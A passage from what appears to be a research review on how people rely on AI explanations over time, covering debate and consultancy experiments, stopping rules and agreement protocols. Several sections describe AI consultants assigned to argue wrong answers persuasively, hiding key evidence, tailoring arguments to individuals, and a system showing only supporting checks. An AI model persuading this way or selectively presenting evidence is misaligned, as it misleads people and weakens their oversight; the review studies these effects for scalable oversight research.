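Spreading the work over short sessions did not slow the rise in over-reliance among people who saw explanations. Over-reliance fell slightly among those who did short sessions without explanations, but each of the four groups had only about 12 people, so this difference may well be chance. The short sessions also weren't much of a rest, and participants complained about how many there were, so the comparison can't rule out tiredness as the cause of the rise.

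Zhang and colleagues point out that people might come to trust an AI more over time, however the tasks are arranged. Their figures give this some support. Averaged over the four groups, the fitted lines imply that agreement with the model rose by about nine percentage points over the series, both on the predictions it got wrong and on those it got right. There was no sign that people had become worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. Because 80% of the predictions were right, the increased agreement would have raised people's accuracy by about five points. These are rough estimates from a small sample.

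In *It Seems Smart but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. When the model was accurate, people's stated trust increased over the series and their reliance on it did not decline. Explanations that sounded more human raised trust only when the model was accurate, so people may have been responding to its past accuracy as well as to how it sounded.

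Whatever the cause, a single over-reliance rate for a whole session depends on how long the session lasted. By the Munich line, the rate would have been about 48% if the experiment had stopped after ten biographies and 53% if it had gone on to 50. Rates from experiments of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and differences in definition add to the problem. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are safer because everyone does the same number of tasks. They could still mislead if explanations are useful at first and people later stop reading them. Volunteers who used Ardent asked for fewer explanations as their session went on. Researchers could check for this by reporting results block by block, as Zhang and colleagues did.

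Some jobs involve long series of decisions. A radiologist may read dozens of scans in a day, and a content moderator may judge hundreds of posts. Participants' behaviour in the tenth block of an experiment is a better guide to how these people will behave than behaviour in the first. A family doctor who consults a model twice a week is more like a participant in the opening trials, except that days pass between uses.

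### Months and years at work

Few studies have followed people who use AI explanations in their jobs, and those few measure different things. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They could point out its flaws clearly, but their trust in it had grown. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system had set that trust back.

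This seems to conflict with the two experiments on updates, in which people handled a change to the model without much trouble. But those participants had known the old version for only a few minutes. When a planner has spent a year learning where a system goes wrong, each update makes some of that knowledge out of date. Wang and Yin describe an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues that supports this. When an updated model made mistakes on cases the old one had got right, its users made significantly worse decisions.

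Interviews can't show whether the planners relied on the system at the right times, but records of decisions come closer. Walton College of Business' *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research that used about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners could change the forecasts, and they did so less as the algorithms improved, so they evidently noticed the improvement. The research, which also included two laboratory experiments, found that people corrected an AI system's errors more strongly than a traditional model's. Although the research did not study explanations, it suggests that people at work can learn a model's record from outcomes alone, provided that the outcomes arrive, as sales figures do within weeks at a retailer.

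There is much less evidence on explanations in particular. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small trial of a prototype, one participant felt a little more confident by the third use. Another said that the AI's advice was confusing at first but made sense later. The second participant also reported trusting the system completely and expecting no harmful consequences, which is more trust than a hospital would want. These reports don't show whether the participants' decisions improved.

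*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that studies of repeated use examine whether people rely on an AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. It cites research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use feedback from an AI. A planner who overrides a system less each year may have learned that it is good, or may have lost the skill to see where it is wrong. Even a long record of trust and reliance would not show which had happened, so an employer would occasionally have to ask the planner for a forecast before showing the system's.

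## Do more rounds of conversation or debate improve judgement?

In a conversation, unlike a fixed list of explanations, the person can ask about the point that troubles them, and the model can change its argument in reply. This should help when a question brings out a fact or a contradiction that the model would otherwise have left out. It could also do harm, because each objection gives a model that is wrong another chance to find an argument that persuades the person.

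In three experiments, people judged better after three rounds of debate between two AI models. Three rounds with a single model that argued for an assigned answer helped less or not at all. It is much less clear whether three rounds are better than one, because the most direct test used AI models as judges.

### What people learn by asking

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, people answered 55% of the questions correctly before talking to a language model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better to accept the model's original answers, which were correct 75% of the time.

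Asking questions did help some people catch the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, the model's original answer was wrong but the person ended up with the right one. In 40 of these, the person had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. People can't question a fixed explanation in this way. But this kind of questioning works only if a model contradicts itself when it is wrong, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a more capable or deceptive model might not.

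Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation began. By the end, the odds they gave to the model's original answer had roughly tripled, while the other half's odds had risen about fivefold. The participants who had read the arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

More help from the same model can also fail to improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with its reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI also scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions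 were likely to help. In both groups that saw GPT-4's answers, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

### When the model tailors its case

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people relied on AI more appropriately with conversation than with fixed explanations, and others in which people over-relied on a conversational model that was wrong. Its own experiment tested whether a model persuades people more when it tailors its arguments to them.

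Researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank the companies again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. It stated the ranking, defended its first choice, compared the companies in pairs, and then summed up, answering questions along the way. For half of the participants, it also tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income or values.

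With these personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. People also felt more influenced, but the experiment found no difference in how trustworthy, intelligent or correct they thought the model was. The personal arguments also did not detectably change how likely people said they were to invest in each company.

These results measure influence rather than accuracy, because there was no correct ranking and the assigned one was arbitrary. People's confidence in their rankings still rose by about seven points out of 100 on average, though some of the increase may have come from thinking about the companies for longer.

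The number of messages did not predict how far people moved towards the model's ranking, and the conversations with personal arguments were slightly shorter than the others. However, everyone had to send at least five messages and could then choose when to stop, so the experiment can't show what effect a single exchange would have had.

### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, a judge talks with a consultant that may be arguing for the wrong answer. The experimenter assigns the consultant one of two answers, which is right about half the time, and tells it to persuade the judge. The consultant makes its case and the judge asks questions for a fixed number of rounds, then the judge picks an answer.

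In a debate, two equally capable experts argue for opposite answers. In each round, both write an argument after reading the earlier rounds, so each can rebut the other. In some versions the judge only reads the transcript, and in others the judge can also ask questions between rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

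A simple model based on the odds rule shows why an opponent could help. Suppose each argument moves the judge's log-odds by an amount p towards the side it supports, just by being persuasive. Arguments for the right answer move them by a further amount t, because the facts are on their side. If the judge starts undecided, the log-odds in favour of the right answer after n rounds are

$$
\begin{aligned}
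\text{right consultant:}\quad & n(p+t)\\
\text{wrong consultant:}\quad & -np\\
\text{debate:}\quad & n(p+t)-np = nt
\end{aligned}
$$

With p = 0.5 and t = 0.3, after three rounds the judge assigns the right answer a probability of 92% if the consultant is right, 18% if the consultant is wrong, and 71% if there was a debate. A consultant's persuasion accumulates over the rounds whether the consultant is right or wrong. In a debate, the two sides' persuasion cancels out, so only the advantage of being right accumulates.

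The model also shows how debate could fail. If false claims are easier to defend than true ones, t is negative and every round makes the judge worse. If the debaters have used their best evidence by the end of the first round, t falls to zero and later rounds add nothing.

### Three experiments with human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked 21 judges about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The experts, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, had the full text and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Across 953 judgements on 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

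In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. This suggests that an opponent who has read the story helps by quoting the key passage unprompted, since a judge who hasn't read it doesn't know to ask for it. That may be why judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript.

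In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges had no quotations to rely on. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn.

One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The debater defending the false answer had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. The other debater brought up Concorde, so any reader who remembered it could settle the question. A lone consultant arguing for the false answer would have had no reason to mention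 Concorde.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. (The lead author is not the Rahman of the investment experiment.) They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions in both procedures.

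| Experiment | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The first row comes from 92 people in one of Carro and colleagues' five experiments. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up (p = .028 for the overall gain, after correction for multiple tests). The debate mostly moved people in the right direction, but not very far. Their final score of 57.6% has a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

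The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it appears in the table. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The difference between the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance (p is about 0.24 in a simple test).

Two more experiments by Carro and colleagues began with the same kind of debate and then added a group discussion. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. The average gain across all three groups was about ten points, which is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the headline result.

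Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' confidence rose by 16 points out of 100 after a consultancy and by 10 points after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

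### What one adviser can do to a judge

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who began with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Berger and colleagues found much lower rates, 34% and 20%, across their ten datasets of ordinary AI advice. The tasks differ, but three rounds with an adviser who is trying to persuade them seem to make people much more willing to switch, whether the adviser is right or wrong.

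Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both belief groups. The 15.2-point benefit that the paper's abstract reports for people with mainstream views is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The sceptics improved with a consultant too, and the 4.7 points by which debate beat consultancy for them could be due to chance.

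These comparisons also give debate an easy opponent. The consultants were wrong about half of the time, whereas people normally consult a model because they expect it to be right. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, one can work out how judges would have done with a better adviser. They ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a right consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the consultant is right with probability w, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

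$$0.84\,w + 0.37\,(1-w)$$

Judges talking with a single AI consultant would exceed the 70.1% accuracy they achieved with debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time. With a consultant that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be about 75%. People would probably also trust such a consultant more, which would raise accuracy further but make its mistakes harder to catch. Debate still looks better for finding errors, because judges chose the right answer in only 37% of sessions where the consultant was wrong.

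Recchia and colleagues raised the same problem in 2025, writing that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a supervision procedure such as debate than with a frontier model that argued for the answer it believed. The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues don't settle this, because both teams told the consultant which answer to argue for.

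### Do unsure judges gain more?

Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges improved by about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was not significant however they divided the groups (all p > .15). A difference in this direction would make sense, because a judge who is unsure should have more to gain from a debate than one who has already decided.

Rahman and colleagues' results fit the idea better. Judges who started with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers after a debate, compared with 33.3% for those who started with high confidence. Together with the other rates in the paper, these figures imply that debate raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for judges with low confidence, 11 for those with moderate confidence, and 1 for those with high confidence. These estimates are rough because the low-confidence group was the smallest and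 each person judged several claims.

Very confident people may need something other than more argument. But they also started out more accurate, at about 70%, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

### Testing the number of rounds

None of these results shows whether the number of rounds matters, because every debate had three. Carro and colleagues asked people for their answers only before the first turn and after the last one, so the whole gain could have come from the opening arguments.

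Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates and consultancies, up to six rounds, with AI models as judges. In debate, the judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds.

The simple model above predicts the opposite for debate, where every round should help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater for the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But in another of their analyses, GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing draft arguments were, and its ratings fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Both findings could be true if later rounds contain useful material that only a strong judge can follow. Repetition may also play a part. In the debates that human judges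 got wrong, the debater for the right answer often reused quotations from earlier rounds, which added no new evidence.

In consultancy, the AI judges seem to have become more sceptical as they asked more questions. Right and wrong consultants both became less persuasive with more rounds, but the wrong ones must have become less persuasive by a larger margin, since accuracy rose. An extra round may therefore help a judge more when there is only one adviser, because only the judge can challenge what the adviser says.

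People may respond differently from AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debates that helped people made no difference to several AI judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after reading them. Khan and colleagues' human judges were also much better than any of their AI judges, so they might cope with six rounds as well as GPT-4-Turbo did, but they might also get bored.

Experiments with people offer some hints. Carro and colleagues mention two from 2022 in which debates of one and two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues found that three rounds did help on questions from the same dataset, but their arguments were written by language models rather than by people, as in the earlier experiments. They chose three rounds partly so that each debater could attack in the second and defend in the third, and partly because judges in debates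 run by Michael and colleagues had tended to stop too early when they could choose when to end.

Khan and colleagues also surveyed their human judges. Of the 16 who replied, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. More rounds might not have improved their judgement, though, since people's preferences were a poor guide to accuracy in several of the experiments on explanation formats.

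The amount of text may have little effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested arguments of 80 to 110 words and arguments of 300 to 350 words. In all their human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, judges' accuracy after a debate without questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

Talking to other judges after the debate did not help either. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they ended the discussion 15 points more confident than they had been before the debate. A majority vote among three people who had read the same debate was about as accurate, at 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes produced 65.3%.

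### Why long conversations can look harmful

When people choose how long to talk, longer conversations may go with worse answers. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered factual questions with a model's help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people were significantly less likely to be right if the conversation had gone beyond one turn. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

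This doesn't mean that the extra turns did damage. People who know the answer, or who get a clear reply at once, have no reason to continue. Hard questions keep them talking, and they get more of those wrong anyway. In this invented example, people answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| Questions | Right after one turn | Right after more than one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
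| Hard | 15 of 30 (50%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| All | 87 of 110 (79%) | 61 of 90 (68%) |

Longer conversations are associated with better answers on both kinds of question, by five points on one and ten on the other. But in the bottom row, which combines the two kinds, answers from longer conversations look 11 points worse because most of those conversations are about hard questions. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

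Recchia and colleagues found no such link in their own experiment. That fits this explanation, because they chose questions that nearly everyone would find hard, so differences in difficulty were less likely to create a false pattern. It also fits their account of the older data, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer, both of which keep conversations short.

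Long conversations can improve the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning and then answer 72 new questions. Imitating one participant, whose conversations were particularly long, raised its score from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because the extra steps made it reconsider its first answer. This was the best result out of 192 participants, so some of the gain was probably luck.

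An experimenter can keep question difficulty from skewing the results by setting the number of rounds in advance and comparing debates of different lengths on the same questions, as Khan and colleagues did for their AI judges. People can't judge the same question afresh at each length, so the experimenter would have to assign them to lengths at random. It would also help to ask them for a probability after every round and to include debates whose later rounds only repeat the first. If confidence rises as much after repeated rounds as after new ones, people are counting the same evidence twice.

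## When should the explaining stop?

A sequence of explanations can end when the person feels convinced, when another round is no longer worth the effort, when the person and the model agree, or when the system decides to stop. The stopping rule affects both how much explanation people see and which cases get more of it. For example, if people stop as soon as they are convinced, someone who sensibly resists a wrong answer will see more arguments for it than someone who accepts it at once.

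### Stop when convinced

The volunteers who used Ardent could keep asking for explanations until they had made up their minds. To see the effect this rule can have, suppose a person and a model disagree on a question with two possible answers, and each is right half the time. Each explanation convinces the person with probability 0.4 if the model is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The person keeps asking until convinced. Within n explanations, the person accepts a fraction 1 − 0.6ⁿ of the model's right answers and 1 − 0.8ⁿ of its wrong ones.

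| Explanations available | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 58% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 53% | 55% |

After one explanation, the person is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. After ten, they accept nearly everything, so their acceptance is very weak evidence that the model is right.

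Accuracy peaks at three explanations. By then the person has accepted most of the right answers, and the model is wrong in 70% of the cases where they are still unconvinced. A fourth explanation would therefore persuade more people who should keep their answer than people who should change it. The best limit depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right in two-thirds of the disagreements, the limit would be five.

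With more explanations, a person's refusal to accept the AI's answer becomes stronger evidence that the answer is wrong, while acceptance becomes weaker evidence that it is right. After one explanation, people remain unconvinced by 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so their doubt is only weak evidence of a mistake. After five explanations, the figures are 8% and 33%. A hospital that used this rule could learn more from the doctors who still disagreed at the end than from those who had been persuaded.

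These numbers are based on the assumption that each explanation is equally likely to convince someone, whatever came before. Real explanations often repeat each other, and people get tired, so acceptance would probably rise more slowly.

A well-calibrated reader can stop when convinced without this problem. Being calibrated means that when such a reader is 90% sure of something, it is true 90% of the time. If they accept an answer only when their belief reaches 90%, at most 10% of the answers they accept will be wrong, however many explanations they read. There is also a limit on how many wrong answers can ever convince them. If their belief starts at p and they accept at b, then

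$$P(\text{ever convinced}\mid\text{model wrong})\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{b}$$

A reader who starts at 50% can accept at most one in nine wrong answers. Accepting one requires the odds to rise ninefold. When the model is wrong, the reader's accumulated likelihood ratio averages 1 at every step, so it can reach 9 in at most a ninth of cases. In the invented example, by contrast, five explanations were enough to persuade the reader to accept two-thirds of the wrong answers.

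Double counting removes this protection. If four explanations restate one point that favors the answer 2 to 1, a reader who starts at 50% and counts them separately will accept the answer with 94% confidence. The correct figure is 67%, so a third of the answers they accept in this way will be wrong.

Selected evidence has a similar effect. Suppose a system runs ten independent checks on its answer, and each check supports a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The system shows only the checks that support its answer, and stops after showing four. A reader who doesn't know about the selection will again be 94% sure of the answer. But the system can find at least four supporting checks for 35% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. The four checks therefore favor the answer by only about 2.7 to 1, and the reader should be 73% sure.

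### Pay for each round

A penalty for each round gives people a reason to stop before they run out of explanations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used such a penalty in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so the judge had to rely on the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal.

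After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. The final score was

$$S=\log_2(p)-0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who was certain and right at once would score 0. Someone who said 50% without hearing anything would score −1, and someone who gave the right answer only 5% would score about −4.3. The fee was in points, not money. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average.

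With this formula, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A calibrated judge with belief q can then expect to score −H(q) before fees, where

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Another round is worth its fee if it should reduce this uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits on average.

| Belief now | Belief after another round | Uncertainty now | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Saving |
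|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% (chance 2/3) or 50% (chance 1/3) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 97% | 99% (chance 7/9) or 90% (chance 2/9) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The judge at 80% should continue and the one at 97% should stop. Above about 99.4%, another round isn't worth running even if it is sure to settle the question.

Looking only one round ahead can make a judge stop too soon. In a debate, both sides make their opening statements without seeing each other's, and the rebuttals come later. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in one side and expects the next round to change nothing but the one after it to settle the matter. Together, the two rounds would remove 0.47 bits of uncertainty for a total penalty of 0.10.

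The rule also depends on how the judge's answer will be used. The scoring formula rewards certainty, but many real decisions depend only on which option the person picks. For those decisions, neither round in the table would help. The judge at 80% would pick the same option after rising to 95%, and could do no better than a coin toss after falling to 50%. The judge at 97% would pick the same option whichever way the round went.

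In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies. Judges ended debates after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after 4.0, although each round allowed the same total amount of text. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the advantage of debate disappeared. The GPT-4 debaters quoted less of the story and often repeated their quotations.

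By the experiment's own score, judging was worthwhile only in debates between people, where judges averaged −0.89. In consultancies with a human expert they averaged −1.24, and they would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The fee for four rounds, about 0.2 points, explains only part of this. Overconfidence lowered the score by roughly as much. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always claimed exactly 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before fees, while the real judges scored about −1.04.

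Even in debates, the judges were right only 88% of the time when they finished with at least 95% confidence. People who stop at a chosen level of confidence, as under the first rule, should therefore expect more mistakes than that level implies.

Michael and colleagues linked 33% of the mistakes in debates to ending too early. In 25% of mistakes, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations, or rewarding right answers more.

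The percentages correspond to about eight of 24 mistakes. Preventing all eight would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 89%, but some might have happened anyway. Michael and colleagues don't report how many correct judgements came after a single round. If a quarter did, stopping after one round would be no more common among mistakes than among correct judgements. Other faults were more common. In 46% of the mistakes, the debater for the right answer had missed important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

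Nor can the experiment show whether charging for rounds improves judgement, because every judge paid the same fee.

### Stop at agreement

Two advisers who disagree will often keep talking until they agree. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, calculated how long this could take for a person and a model. Suppose a doctor and a model have different information about a patient. Their simplest protocol works like this:

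1. The model states a probability, say 70%, that the patient has pneumonia.
2. The doctor replies with their own probability, say 40%.
3. The model revises its figure, the doctor revises theirs, and so on.
4. They stop when two successive figures differ by less than a chosen margin, ε.
5. Both learn the true diagnosis and move on to the next patient.

The calculation requires the doctor's and the model's estimates to be calibrated, given the estimate each is responding to. For example, the doctor may estimate a 40% chance of pneumonia and the model may then estimate 70%. Of all the patients who receive that pair of estimates at the same point in the conversation, 70% must have pneumonia. The doctor's replies to the model must meet the same condition.

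Under this condition, a disagreement can't go on for long, because every reply that differs from the last one makes the forecast better. In the example, moving from 40% to 70% reduces the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09. A reply that differs by at least ε reduces it by at least ε². The average squared error is at most 1 to begin with and can't fall below 0, so there is room for only so many such replies. Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of cases, the two sides agree within

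$$K=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. If they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit is 1/(εδ). They then agree when each side considers the other's action to be within ε of the best one.

For a margin of 10 percentage points and agreement in 90% of cases, these formulas give 1,000 rounds for probabilities and 100 for actions. No doctor would talk to a model for that long, but these are upper limits, and they stay the same however complicated the cases are.

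Collina and colleagues build on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot disagree if each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such reasoners come close to agreement after a limited number of messages. Replacing ideal reasoning with calibration makes the result much more realistic, but calibration is still a demanding requirement for people. The judges studied by Michael and colleagues were not calibrated at high confidence, and in Kovach and colleagues' experiment, people judging ages from photographs hardly responded when an AI confirmed what they already believed.

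Agreement also doesn't mean the answer is right. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example that can be translated to medicine. Suppose a treatment works only if a patient has exactly one of two genetic markers. Each marker is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. The doctor knows whether the patient has the first marker, and the model knows whether the patient has the second. Each gives the treatment a 50% chance of working, so they agree at once and stop. If they had shared what they knew, they would have known for certain whether the treatment would work.

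An explanation would solve this problem by telling the doctor that the model's marker was present, and the doctor would then know whether the treatment would work. Agreement is therefore a poor reason to skip the explanation when the person and the model have different information.

*Collaborative Prediction* also gives conditions under which agreement is enough. Roughly, whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one side must be able to improve slightly on that guess using only its own information. Neither side can do that with the markers.

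Early agreement may also be temporary. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which two parties immediately agree on the best action, but their expected payoff is at most 2^(−C/2) on a scale that goes up to 1, where C is the number of bits they would have to exchange to choose well. If C is 10, the payoff is at most about 0.03. In some problems, the parties would change their minds if they kept talking, and reaching a lasting agreement can take far longer than telling each other everything they know. These problems are deliberate worst cases, so they don't show how often doctors and models would have this trouble.

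In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested stopping at agreement, with AI models in every role. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each turn, both models looked for the central point of their disagreement, then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. The models stopped when their answers matched or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the final verdict.

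The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues report. But the final answers were right only 62.1% of the time on average. That was better than the 49.2% the judges scored after a debate between the same models, but slightly worse than the 64.6% they would have scored by always siding with the stronger model of each pair, although a real judge may not know which model is stronger.

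Jiang and colleagues call a wrong consensus an agreement trap. On each of these questions, one model started with the right answer, so a trap meant that this model had given it up. The judge almost never objected to the wrong consensus.

People can fall into a simpler version of this trap without any conversation. When participants in Kokje and colleagues' study made the same mistake as the face-recognition model, they never saw its advice.

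### Let the system decide

A system can use what it knows about the person and the situation to decide how much help to give. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) explored this with logic puzzles. Participants acted as doctors for sick aliens and used rules to work out which medicine suited each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with an intermediate symptom that explained it and was easy to check.

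In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some got no AI help, some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and some got a random mixture. Half also saw timers meant to make them finish each case within a minute. In the table, an inferior medicine counts as half right. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

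| Help | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at once | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| AI after a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| AI at once | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| AI after a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference when the AI's help appeared. With timers, people who saw the help immediately were much faster but accepted far more bad advice (59%, up from 41%, p = .008). They were still about as accurate as people who answered first, because most of the advice they accepted was good.

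The better arrangement depends on how much harm waiting does. In ten minutes under time pressure, someone who sees the AI's answer at once gets through about 15 cases and loses 3.8 points to errors. Someone who answers first gets through 11 and loses 2.6. An emergency department with a queue might prefer the first, and a pharmacy that must not send out a wrong drug might prefer the second.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied more than average in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. A system could therefore identify over-reliers fairly quickly. Among people under time pressure who got a mixture of help, over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer at once and 70% when they gave their own answer first. Other people were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI's answer at once. This suggests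 asking people to answer first only when the puzzle is hard and they tend to over-rely.

The evidence for such a policy is thin. Swaroop and colleagues looked for these differences after the experiment and did not test a system that acted on them. The relevant group had only about 45 people, half of them over-reliers, and each saw just a few hard puzzles with each kind of help. Spillner and colleagues found that deciding first increased over-reliance, so the benefit may not carry over to tasks where the explanation is harder to check.

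Changing the help from case to case can have side effects too. Without timers, people accepted more bad advice when the AI gave immediate answers only some of the time than when it always did. In the smaller experiment (159 participants), people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after the timers were removed. A system that adjusts its help only to the current deadline would not account for this.

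Srinivasan and Thomason's system used people's trust ratings to decide whether to show an explanation. Li, Zhu and colleagues built a system that also decides when to stop explaining, described in *From Text to Trust* (2025). People predicted someone's income, or whether a defendant would reoffend, aided by a simple AI model's prediction. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support that prediction.

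For each case, the system first estimates the best decision by combining the AI's prediction with a forecast of what people would decide alone. It then estimates how each remaining analysis, and those that might follow it, would change the chance that the person makes that decision. It shows the person the most useful analysis and repeats the calculation. It stops when, by its estimates, no further analysis would raise that chance.

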